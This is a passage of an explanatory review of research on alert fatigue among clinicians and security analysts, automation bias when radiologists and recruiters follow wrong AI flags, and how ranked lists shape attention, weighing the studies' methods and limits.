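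The range gives the lowest and highest results from a group of studies that are all at least 20 years old, so it does not estimate what a typical hospital should expect. Later results also vary widely. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat*, clinicians in outpatient practices around Boston overrode 52% of more than 157,000 alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found an override rate of 95% across 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals. The clinicians studied by Ancker and colleagues accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings they received, so their override rate was outside the range.

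Response rates also vary for interaction alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that clinicians in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals accepted 40% of 24,849 interaction alerts between 2009 and 2011. Those practices had already removed many unimportant alerts. This loose comparison fits the idea that doctors respond more often when alerts are more likely to matter.

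### Is it reasonable to ignore them?

Override rates cannot show whether doctors were right to dismiss the alerts, so *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* also examined eight randomly chosen overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. The researchers judged 338 of the 496 overrides (68.2%) appropriate, which supports reasoned discounting even among the clinicians who dismissed alerts most often. The remaining overrides are harder to defend, because some involved drug combinations that put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

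Clinicians also tend to repeat their earlier decisions. In a study by Ancker and colleagues, clinicians overrode 87.9% of repeated reminders for the same patient when they had overridden the first one, and 51.9% when they had accepted it. Some of this gap must reflect differences between clinicians who usually accept reminders and those who rarely do, but it is also consistent with many overrides of repeated alerts being decisions the clinician had already made.

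It can be hard to tell whether people override alerts out of judgement or habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined all 101,492 drug allergy alerts that prescribers at a large Alabama hospital received in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them, but they had good reason to expect little from these alerts. Only 9.7% involved the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and 70% involved a drug that the patient had received before.

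But prescribers hardly distinguished between the alerts. They overrode 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening and 98.9% of the others. They overrode 98.8% even where the hospital had no record of the patient ever receiving the drug. Doctors who weighed each alert would presumably have accepted noticeably more in these riskier groups. Masud and colleagues suggest that many overrides may be automatic. Doctors at the hospital told them informally that they often see an alert coming and choose a meaningless reason to clear it.

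A doctor who has learned over several years that allergy alerts are almost never useful may have good reason to stop reading them. In the records, her decision looks the same as a mindless reflex. The decision is reasonable only if the time it saves is worth more than the harm from the few important alerts she will miss, and a low share of useful alerts is not enough to show that.

Ancker and colleagues mention another possibility, probability matching, in which people respond to alerts about as often as the alerts turn out to be right. Suppose a doctor receives 100 alerts, 10 of them important, and can't tell which without checking. If she matches, she checks 10 alerts and on average finds one important alert and misses nine. If missing an important alert is as bad as doing 20 checks, then checking everything is as bad as 100 checks, ignoring everything is as bad as 200, and matching is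 as bad as 190. If a miss is only as bad as 5 checks, the totals are 100, 50 and 55. Matching is never better than both alternatives. So when people respond more often to alerts that are more often right, it shows that they learn from experience, but not that they have found the best policy.

The doctor and the hospital may also weigh alerts differently. Reading an alert takes the doctor's time, but if the doctor misses one, the patient suffers most of the harm. Ignoring alerts can therefore benefit a busy doctor even when it does more harm than good overall.

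### What junior doctors report

Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors from 10 Australian hospital sites. Several accounts fit the idea that doctors pay attention when an alert has consequences for them. One doctor was grateful for alerts about the drugs patients take home, because the doctor would be legally responsible for a mistake. Doctors gave less priority to alerts sent to a whole team, and one said that "if it was sent to everyone, it's everyone's job".

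Other accounts fit overload or habituation. One doctor described getting up to ten alerts in a single encounter and struggling to tell which were worth stopping for. Another said that after an alert has appeared 20 times in a day, people stop paying attention whatever its colour, which suggests that a new design may not restore attention. However, the doctors rarely blamed the number of alerts alone, and complained about volume when alerts were repetitive or irrelevant, or arrived together. Pagers, phone calls and WhatsApp messages added to the load, but a count of alerts in the record system would not include them.

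Some doctors learned from their colleagues to ignore alerts. One described watching others click through them while complaining about the inconvenience. A new doctor may therefore start dismissing an alert before she has seen it often enough to become habituated to it or to judge its value.

Surprisingly, some participants in Newton and colleagues' study felt less fatigue from alerts they considered useless. The one doctor quoted on this point explained that the hospital's alerts were not effective, so the doctors didn't rely on them and there was "no fatigue involved". This makes sense if giving alerts less attention relieves overload, since a doctor who has decided that an alert is not worth reading only has to click past it. Newton and colleagues similarly suggest that quick overrides may help doctors avoid burnout.

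This doctor has severe alert fatigue if it is defined by behaviour, but reports none. Newton and colleagues recommend adding self-reports to the usual measures, but a survey that asked only whether alerts were tiring would miss the doctors who had given up on them. The finding also has narrow support. Other participants found irrelevant alerts frustrating, and one said that bad experiences had left them "suspicious of alerts in general". If useless alerts make doctors distrust useful ones, this goes beyond reasoned discounting, because the doctors are judging some alerts by their experience of others.

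### Does attention fade over a shift?

There is little evidence on vigilance decline among people who handle alerts. Doctors in Newton and colleagues' study reported more fatigue late at night and at the end of a shift, but they attributed the end-of-shift fatigue to workload. They also reported more fatigue at the start of a shift, when they knew too little about the patients to respond well. Vigilance decline would not explain this early fatigue, since they had only just begun work.

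*Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* offers an indirect check on whether tired clinicians dismiss more alerts. In this trial of fluid restriction for heart failure, alerts prompted hospital clinicians to enrol patients. The 216 clinicians received 1,191 of these alerts, and on the same days they saw a median of 28 unrelated ones. The share of alerts that arrived out of hours did not differ significantly between clinicians who gave a definite answer and those who dismissed the alert. But time of day is a poor substitute for time on shift, because a doctor who has just started a night shift may not be tired.

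A proper test would record how long each person had been working and how busy they were when each alert arrived. It should measure discrimination (d′), the ability to tell real alerts from false ones, as well as the response rate, because an analyst who responds less often late in the night may only have become more reluctant to act.

Vigilance decline is also a more plausible explanation for some interfaces than for others. A security analyst reading a long queue has to notice the one unusual entry herself, whereas a doctor does not have to watch for a pop-up that covers the screen.

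### How security analysts cope

Ndichu and colleagues cite a qualitative study by Alahmadi and colleagues (2022), in which security analysts reported that their decisions got worse under a sustained stream of false positives. These reports reflect the analysts' perceptions rather than measured accuracy, and overload, vigilance decline or both could explain them.

In a security centre, a "false positive" can be an alert that the software raised correctly. Nearly half of the alerts in Yang and colleagues' data, for example, correctly matched a detection rule but had a legitimate explanation. An analyst may call such an alert false because it requires no action, while the engineer who wrote the rule considers it correct. If analysts discount alerts because so many are of this kind, a more accurate detector will not be enough to regain their attention. The system would also need information about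 which unusual activity is normal for that organisation.

Ndichu and colleagues list blanket suppression rules among the habits that analysts adopt when they face a steady stream of poor alerts. A suppression rule hides every alert of a certain kind, so one analyst's decision can affect all her colleagues for months. An analyst who instead skims by severity leaves the low-rated alerts in the queue, where someone else might open them. Hospital staff sometimes do something similar to suppression. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on body-worn monitors, describes cases where staff deliberately disabled or avoided alarms because experience had shown that nurses could not sustain the burden.

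These habits can lead people to discount alerts permanently. If the software improves after an analyst has hidden a type of alert, she will never see the better alerts that should change her mind. A doctor who clears every warning unread won't notice an improvement either.

### Is "fatigue" the right word, and does attention recover?

"Fatigue" describes an analyst who is tired at the end of a long night, but it is misleading for a rested doctor who ignores an alert because it has been wrong for years. Rest would not change her mind, and a reminder to be more careful would make her spend more time on alerts that are still mostly useless. If she has learned to discount the alerts, her attention should recover once they improve and she has had a chance to notice.

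There is little evidence on whether people become more responsive to alerts once irrelevant ones are removed. Ancker and colleagues cite a before-and-after study in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a children's hospital retired irrelevant alerts. But the rate could fall that much even if pharmacists treated the remaining alerts as before. Suppose they override 930 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital then removes 500 that they always overrode. They would now override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%. To show recovery, a study would have to find that staff responded to the retained alerts more often, or more appropriately, than they used to.

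Newton and colleagues' interviews suggest that doctors can break the habit of dismissing alerts, at least for a while. Some began to read alerts again after a change of role or after an error that they blamed on alert fatigue. They tended to slip back into dismissing them, and one doctor described becoming complacent again when nothing had gone wrong for a long time. Reasoned discounting would predict this relapse, since nobody had made the alerts more useful, but so would habituation.

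## Why do people follow AI flags that are wrong?

People follow wrong AI flags partly because checking a flag takes longer than accepting it. The AI's answer can also influence how they interpret the evidence, and contradicting the AI may seem riskier than agreeing with it. When the AI flags nothing, people often assume there is nothing to find. These explanations overlap, and most experiments measure how often people follow wrong advice without establishing why.

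### Saving effort

*Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites Skitka and colleagues' argument that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to use all the information they have. It also mentions a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases.

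Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models the choice between checking and accepting. A recruiter sees an AI's score for a job candidate and works out the probability that the candidate is good enough to interview:

P(good) = p × s^(a−1) ÷ (p × s^(a−1) + (1 − p) × (1 − s)^(a−1))

Here s is the score (from 0 to 1), p is the share of candidates who are good enough, and a is the AI's precision. When a is 1, the score carries no information. The recruiter can decide on the score alone or examine the application, which in the model always reveals the right answer but subtracts C from her payoff. If a correct decision is worth 1, examining the application is worth 1 − C, so she does it only when P(good) is between C and 1 − C.

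Suppose half of the candidates are good enough, C is 0.1 and the AI gives someone a score of 0.8. If a is 2, P(good) is 80%, so the recruiter checks the application and gets the answer right. If a is 3, P(good) is 94%, so she skips the check and is wrong about 6% of the time. The better AI leads to worse decisions, even though the recruiter is behaving sensibly, because for her the effort of checking outweighs the occasional mistake. Her employer may still want her to check, because it wants the right candidates. In the model, accuracy recovers only when the AI is precise enough to make hardly any mistakes.

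### Anchoring on the AI's answer

Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust it too little. A radiologist who sees the AI's label "probably harmless" before she examines a shadow on a scan may find the shadow less suspicious than she would have otherwise.

AI can also change a judgement that someone has already made. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had revised their readings of mammograms (breast X-rays) after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the BI-RADS rating, the standard measure of how suspicious a mammogram looks, their reasons were split fairly evenly between noticing a finding they had missed, trusting the AI more than their own first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust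 in the AI, so some became more certain without seeing anything new in the image.

People may treat advice from other people much as they treat advice from AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment that gave doctors the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, which suggests that over-reliance can be explained without a special faith in computers.

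### Sharing responsibility with the machine

Doctors may follow up on an AI flag even when they doubt it. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) includes comments from radiologists who had used AI to look for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. Two said they would feel compelled to follow up on an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Another said that AI findings also unsettle the doctors who refer patients, so a radiologist who disagrees with a finding has to justify the disagreement.

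These radiologists could still recognise a false flag, so better training in spotting AI errors would not help them much. The legal pressure is also stronger when the AI flags something than when it does not. If a radiologist wrongly dismisses a flag, there is a record that the AI flagged the finding, whereas if she and the AI both miss an aneurysm, she may expect some of the blame to fall on the AI.

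### Reading silence as clearance

Many of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study assumed the manufacturer had designed the software to catch nearly every aneurysm, and showed little concern about any it might have missed. This may well be reasonable most of the time because, as the earlier security example showed, even a mediocre system is almost always right about unflagged items when real cases are rare.

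Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on medical images. According to *The message matters*, earlier research found that people missed more cancers when the software left a cancer unmarked or marked the wrong place than when they had no software.

An unmarked scan also takes more work to check than a flag. A radiologist can check a flag by looking closely at one spot, but she has to search all of an unmarked scan, which the software seemed to have already done for her.

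### Radiologists given wrong ratings

In the best-known experiment on automation bias in mammography, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

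The table shows how often radiologists chose the correct rating. The last column combines the two results for all 40 mammograms.

| Experience | AI suggestion correct (28 cases) | AI suggestion wrong (12 cases) | All 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

A radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have been right in 70% of cases. The less experienced groups did worse because they followed many wrong suggestions and rejected some correct ones. Only the very experienced radiologists did about as well as the supposed AI, and even they were wrong in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

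The gap between the middle columns probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions presumably raised accuracy in one column while wrong ones lowered it in the other. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how often the radiologists would have been right alone. Choosing a neighbouring category also counted as an error, even if it made no difference to the patient, so the 19.8% is not the share of cancers that inexperienced radiologists caught. In the Dutch screening programme, for example, a woman with a rating of 1 (no sign of cancer) or 2 (a harmless finding) needs no further tests (Gommers, 2026, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*).

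Sánchez points out that an AI wrong in 12 of 40 cases is far less accurate than systems in clinical use, and that the radiologists knew no patient would suffer from their mistakes. These are good reasons not to apply the percentages to hospitals.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* recorded people's answers before and after they saw an AI's output, and found a smaller effect. Participants interpreting X-ray images became 13.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 4.8 points less accurate when it was wrong. Among students, the drop was 9.6 points. The effect may be smaller because the comparison was fairer, but committing to an answer first may also have made participants more resistant to bad advice.

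### Cancers the AI did not mark

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared the same readers with and without a commercial AI system. Ten readers from the UK's National Health Service breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, first read 60 cases without the AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, they read the same cases with the AI, which marked any area it scored 10 or more out of 100. The full study was published in *Radiology* in July 2026.

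The AI missed a cancer in 14 cases. On these, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it, so a typical reader caught ten of the cancers alone but only five or six with the AI. In another 14 cases, the AI marked something in a woman who did not have cancer. Median specificity on these rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, so a typical reader correctly cleared three of the women alone and five or six with the AI.

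Readers therefore seem to have been misled less by false flags than by missing ones. This is consistent with false flags taking less effort to catch, since a reader can quickly examine a flag and dismiss it. But it does not explain why readers would do better on these cases with a false flag than with no flag at all.

The scores an AI gives its flags may affect how people respond to them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI had marked three areas, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something as suspicious when they read it without the AI, but only two did so with the AI. They may have taken the low scores to mean that the areas were probably harmless, in which case they were following the AI's scores even though they seemed to be rejecting its marks.

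We also can't conclude that false flags are safe. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes the readers as handling them well, but a specificity of 39% means a typical reader still judged eight or nine of the 14 healthy women to have something suspicious.

### What the eye tracking adds

When reading the cancers that the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Fixations also became slightly shorter in one group of cases, falling from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, but sources disagree on which group. AuntMinnie reports this for the missed cancers. Taib and colleagues' abstract reports it for the healthy women with false marks, as does a passage that Hall quotes from the full paper, so this version is more likely to be correct.

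Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, argues from eye-tracking data that readers missed the cancers because they searched less when the AI reassured them. But the drop in searching amounts to only about one fixation over a 30-second reading, while the number of cancers found fell by almost half. The lost fixation may often have been the one that would have landed on the cancer, or readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to compare how often readers' eyes landed on the cancer with and without the AI.

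### How far to trust the mammography result

All ten readers worked without AI first, so some of the difference between rounds may come from reading the cases a second time rather than from the AI. Memory is an unlikely explanation for the fall in sensitivity, because remembering cases after six weeks would probably have helped readers find more cancers in the second round. A general drop in how readily they called something suspicious is harder to rule out, because it would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, as happened here.

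The signal detection model described earlier gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. A shift towards caution large enough to explain the improvement on the healthy women would, by itself, have lowered sensitivity on the missed cancers from 71% to about 51%, so something else would have to explain the rest of the fall to 39%. The AI may have caused the general shift too, but the evidence would have been better if half of the readers had started with the AI.

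The mix of cases was also very different from ordinary screening. Forty of the 60 women had cancer, whereas Gommers reports that Dutch screening found cancer in 0.72% of participants in 2024. People miss more cancers when cancer is rare, as vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe notes in a comment quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025). The AI was wrong in 28 cases. Readers in a real clinic would see it make fewer mistakes, which might lead them to trust it more when it flags nothing. For both reasons, the experiment could understate the problem.

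But Taib and colleagues' study may also overstate the problem. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists reading a test set with many added cancers had much higher sensitivity and much lower specificity than the original screening readers. AI support then lowered their sensitivity by 7% and raised their specificity by 28%, moving them back towards normal practice. Taib and colleagues' readers may likewise have been unusually ready to suspect cancer when they worked alone. If so, 71% is higher than they would achieve at work, and the fall to 39% exaggerates the harm the AI would do there.

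The sample is also small. The fall in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), but ten readers and 14 missed cancers are too few to estimate its size precisely. Hall reports that Taib and colleagues also note that they used only one company's software and that the readers had limited experience with AI.

Taib and colleagues recommend that manufacturers focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks. They add that manufacturers should do this without increasing the number of marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. Lowering the threshold would add marks, so manufacturers would need a more accurate AI to meet both recommendations.

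### When the AI is usually right

AI can also improve radiologists' performance by directing their attention. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), by Jessie Gommers and colleagues, tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. With AI support, the radiologists detected cancer more accurately. They also spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less time looking at the rest of the breast.

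Overall accuracy improved, but RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* reports no evidence of a difference in average sensitivity, specificity or reading time. The accuracy measure was probably based on how suspicious the radiologists rated each case, and those ratings can improve without changing many decisions about which women need more tests.

Gommers suggested that low AI scores reassured the radiologists and helped them move quickly through normal cases, while high scores prompted a second look. The same behaviour could have produced Taib and colleagues' result. Radiologists who spend less time on unmarked areas do better when the cancer is in a marked area but worse when it is elsewhere, and Taib and colleagues deliberately included many cases with cancer outside the marked areas.

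The net benefit of AI support therefore depends on how often each kind of case occurs. Suppose that 10,000 women attend screening, 72 of them have cancer, and the AI fails to mark seven of the cancers. If radiologists' sensitivity on those seven falls by 32 percentage points, they miss about two more cancers. The AI would offset this loss if it raised their sensitivity on the other 65 by about 3.5 points.

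The best evidence on the overall balance of benefit and harm favours AI support. Sánchez describes the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned more than 100,000 women in Sweden to standard or AI-supported screening. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and the rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was no worse with AI support. Any harm from over-reliance therefore did not outweigh the benefits on these measures, but radiologists may still have relied too much on the AI.

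### False aneurysms and experience

Kim and colleagues tested false flags more directly. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. In each session they had AI for half of the scans, which avoids the fixed-order problem in Taib and colleagues' study. The AI had wrongly marked something as an aneurysm in ten of the scans.

The AI's false marks had the largest effect on three trainees with a year or less of experience in brain imaging. Without AI, they were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings of the wrongly marked spots. With AI, they were certain in only 7, and their recommendations for follow-up MRI scans on these spots rose from 9 to 21. Among three moderately experienced radiologists, the number of certain readings fell from 18 to 14, which was not statistically significant. Three very experienced radiologists were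 certain in 19 readings both with and without AI.

The trainees also gained the most from the AI. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though the fall could be due to chance. If a missed aneurysm is much worse than an unnecessary scan, as the participants believed, the trainees may have been right to give the AI's marks a lot of weight. Some of their follow-up recommendations reflected over-reliance, but always ignoring the AI would have been worse for patients with aneurysms.

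The experiment probably encouraged people to rely on the AI. The researchers first showed participants five correct AI findings to build trust, and told them to look at the AI's marks before the original images. They also chose the cases to study false marks, so the experiment offers little evidence about aneurysms the AI misses. All three groups read faster with AI, by 19% to 28%, so the experienced radiologists saved time without being misled by the false marks. It is less clear whether they would still have noticed an unmarked aneurysm at that speed.

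### Do recruiters try less when the AI is better?

To test his model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters. He asked each to review 44 job applications and pick candidates with strong maths skills to interview, and he checked their choices against real test scores. He randomly assigned them to work alone or with an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and told those with the AI how accurate it was. The main results cover the last 32 applications, after a practice period with feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

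Recruiters working alone averaged 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer, perhaps because they were checking its advice, while those with the 85% AI spent about the same time as those working alone. How often recruiters clicked to reveal more information did not differ significantly between the groups. "Falling asleep at the wheel" is a misleading description, because the 85% AI did not make recruiters noticeably less careful than they would have been without it.

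The evidence that the weaker AI led to better decisions is also limited. Recruiters working alone were right 72.3% of the time. The 75%-accurate AI raised this by 3.1 percentage points and the 85%-accurate AI by 2.1, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference was clearer on a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence, but its statistical significance was still only borderline (p = 0.05 to 0.06).

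The recruiters with the 85% AI were right about 74% of the time, so accepting every recommendation would have raised their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. In Dell'Acqua's model, someone who makes an effort always finds the right answer, but these recruiters were less accurate alone than the AI was. To fix that, an employer would have had to help them recognise which recommendations were wrong. Making them more attentive or giving them a worse AI would not have been enough.

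Recruiters who reported considerable hiring experience gained more from the 75% accurate AI than less experienced recruiters did, but less from the nearly perfect AI. Dell'Acqua attributes this to experienced recruiters being more willing to depart from the AI's advice, which helped when the advice was often wrong but hurt when it was almost always right.

### Racially biased recommendations

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would correct an AI that favoured candidates of one race. The 528 participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were similarly qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations and based the moderate level of bias on tests of real language models.

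Participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates without AI, but their choices followed the AI's when its recommendations were biased. For high-status jobs, a moderately biased AI favoured White candidates in about 74% of cases, and participants did so in 75%. When the AI recommended only White candidates, participants favoured them in 90% of cases. When it recommended only non-White candidates, participants favoured them in about 91%.

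Participants who rated the AI's recommendations as low quality were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only non-White candidates. This supports the view that over-reliance lies in how people behave rather than in their attitude to the AI, and it means that surveys of trust are a poor way to detect it.

The four main candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by using the AI's recommendation to break the tie. The result therefore does not show that people would choose a weak candidate because an AI recommended one. Wilson and colleagues excluded every trial in which someone chose the unsuitable candidate, whom the AI never recommended. This removed careless answers, but it may also have removed some participants who were ignoring the AI. The discrimination was still real, but because each decision was defensible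 on its own, it appears only when many decisions lean the same way. A recruiter who reviews one shortlist at a time may never notice it.

Wilson and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect with an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations by timing how quickly people sort words and pictures. Participants who took a test about race and social status before choosing candidates were up to 13% more likely to make choices that went against common stereotypes. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the comparisons between individual groups was. The researchers reported no significant change in how closely people followed the AI, so the test may have weakened participants' own stereotypes without making them less dependent on the AI's recommendations.

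## What does rank order do to attention?

Rank order affects attention in three ways. People may never open the items near the bottom of a list, they may examine low items less carefully when they do open them, and they may think better of the top item because it comes first. Suppose an AI scores 60 job applications and lists them for a recruiter from highest to lowest. If she stops at number 25, she never sees a strong applicant at number 50. If she reads all 60 but hurries through the last 20, she may overlook the experience that makes number 50 suitable. And if numbers 1 and 2 are equally good, she may prefer number 1 because the AI put it first.

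These effects need different evidence. The software's log shows which applications the recruiter never opened. Detecting hurried reading requires knowing which low-ranked applicants were good and counting how many of them the recruiter missed after opening their files. To detect unearned merit, a researcher has to move the same applicant to another position and see whether people's opinion of the applicant changes. Starting at the top can be sensible, because a good order is informative, but it becomes a mistake when readers give an item's position more weight than the evidence in it.

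### Search results in a secretly altered order

Web search provided some of the earliest evidence, because researchers could rearrange the results without anyone noticing. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of Cornell University students as they used Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. They paid much less attention to results below the sixth or so, which they had to scroll to see. Once they had scrolled, rank made less difference to what they looked at.

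The first result might get more clicks only because it is usually better. To check, the researchers ran a second phase with 22 students. Some saw Google's normal order, some saw the first two results swapped, and some saw the whole page reversed. None of the students suspected any manipulation. Separate judges decided which results looked more relevant. The table combines the normal and swapped groups and counts the searches in which a student clicked only one of the top two results.

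| Judges' opinion | Clicked only the first result | Clicked only the second result |
|---|---|---|
| First more relevant | 34 | 2 |
| Equally relevant | 20 | 4 |
| Second more relevant | 15 | 9 |

Students clicked the more relevant result in 34 of 36 cases when it was first, but in only 9 of 24 when it was second. Google's ranking might explain this difference if its first result is much better than the second when it is better, but only slightly worse when it is worse. Swapping the two results should reverse that pattern, but students in the swapped group still chose the first result in 10 of the 17 cases where the judges preferred the second. The numbers are small, and several clicks came from the same student, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

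Students who saw the reversed page read more of the summaries, but this only partly made up for the bad order. The results they clicked had an average position on the page of 4.03, compared with 2.66 for the normal order. If they had clicked the same results as students who saw the normal order, the average would have been about 8.3, since the page listed ten results. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues) also found that students examined a degraded list more closely but still did less well. This is not independent confirmation, because much the same team used the same three orders.

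*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* (Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski) reports a 2016 replication with 25 German students, which had more favourable results. Position affected what the students looked at more than relevance did, but relevance had much more influence on what they clicked. Google's top result received up to 80% of first clicks in first place, about 55% in second place and about 50% at the bottom of the page. Most of the drop came from moving the result down one place, though each figure comes from a different group of only about eight students.

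Reviewers may not do as well. Most of the students were taking courses related to library and information studies, and half of the tasks asked for a particular web page, which is easy to recognise. The students also rated the results after choosing, so some may have rated a result highly because they had clicked it. Even in web search, Guan and Cutrell (2007) found in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank* that people searched for longer and succeeded less often when the right result was low on the page.

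### Is it effort or trust in the sorter?

People may favour the top of a list because lower items take more effort to reach, or because they believe that the sorter has put the best items first. Fong, Natan and Pantle (2024), in *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings*, use a standard model of search to show why these two accounts are hard to separate. A shopper sees part of a product's value, a, on the list. She can pay a cost, c, in time or effort, to open its page and learn the rest, which she expects to be worth μ on average, with a standard deviation of σ. Her reservation value for the product determines when she opens it:

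reservation value = a + μ + σ × ζ(c ÷ σ)

Here ζ is a function that falls as the cost rises. She opens products in order of reservation value, highest first, and stops when the best one she has found is worth more than the reservation value of every product she hasn't opened.

Suppose σ is 1. A product's reservation value falls by about 0.9 if the cost of opening it rises from 0.1 to 0.4, or if the cost stays the same but the shopper expects the product to be 0.9 worse. Someone who studied only her clicks could not tell whether she disliked scrolling or trusted the order. Secretly shuffling the list wouldn't help, because she would still believe that the best products were at the top.

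To separate the influence of effort from that of belief in the ranking, Fong and colleagues told one group of participants that the order was random. If participants understood and believed this, any remaining preference for the top should come from effort. A second group saw a random order without being told, and a third saw a list that generally put the products with the best hidden qualities first. They found that both effort and belief contributed, and that belief was a major part of the effect. In the third group, the preference for the top grew as participants learned that the order was informative.

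In a second study, the researchers changed an informative order to a random one without telling participants, who kept favouring the top for several rounds. The researchers also tried an order that put the worst products in the top two places, as a shop might do to promote its own goods. A model without learning predicted that shoppers would lose 3.3% of their benefit. A model in which shoppers gradually learned to distrust the top two places predicted a loss of 0.84%.

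The two accounts imply different remedies. If effort is the problem, an employer can shorten the list or show more details without a click, but telling staff that the order is unreliable will not make the lower items easier to reach. If belief is the problem, staff need to know what the order is based on and how often important items are ranked low, and a bigger screen will not help much.

Beliefs may also be harder to correct at work than in the experiment, where participants learned a product's hidden value as soon as they opened it. A security analyst who never opens low-ranked alerts won't discover that some were worth opening.

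### The pull of first place

Ranking can influence people even when it adds no information. *Ranked lists skew decision-makers' choices toward top option* (2021), a summary from the American Psychological Association, describes experiments by Jinseok Chun and Richard Larrick. In one, participants chose among six restaurants with ratings for food, service and overall quality. Of the participants who saw only the ratings, 30% chose the restaurant with the best overall rating, compared with 42% of those who also saw a ranking. Participants knew that the ranking came from the overall ratings already on their screens.

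Chun and Larrick found that people spent more time reading about the top option, so they tended to learn its strengths and overlook those of the others. The effect also appeared in a hiring decision. It appeared even when the researchers numbered the options from 3 to 8, which suggests that being first in the list matters more than being numbered 1.

The restaurant result does not show that rankings made decisions worse. Another restaurant had a better food rating, and choosing between the two was a matter of taste. People may also have taken the ranking as a sign that the overall rating was the one that mattered. But adding ranks to applicants' scores could change a recruiter's shortlist in the same way, by favouring the top applicant more than the scores alone would.

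### Ranked job applicants

*The application of AI in digital HRM* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2024) tested how people use a ranked list of applicants. In the study, 93 people, about 90% of them students, saw a mock dashboard of ten applicants supposedly ranked by an AI. They had up to ten minutes to choose and rank the best five for a management job, and then did the same for a second job. Each time, the dashboard placed two applicants too high and one too low, and participants could find the errors only by opening the applicants' profiles.

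In the first task, 36 participants viewed the top-ranked applicant's profile more than any other, and 20 did so in the second. An even spread would have given each applicant fewer than ten such participants. Participants who spread their views more evenly across applicants made better selections. In 31 of the 186 decisions, the participant opened no profiles. All 31 selections contained errors, as one would expect when the evidence was in the profiles.

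Malin and colleagues did not show anyone the same applicants in a different order, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of rank from the effect of the scores and CV keywords on the first screen. The drop from 36 to 20 might also mean that some people clicked the first applicant in the first task just to learn how the dashboard worked.

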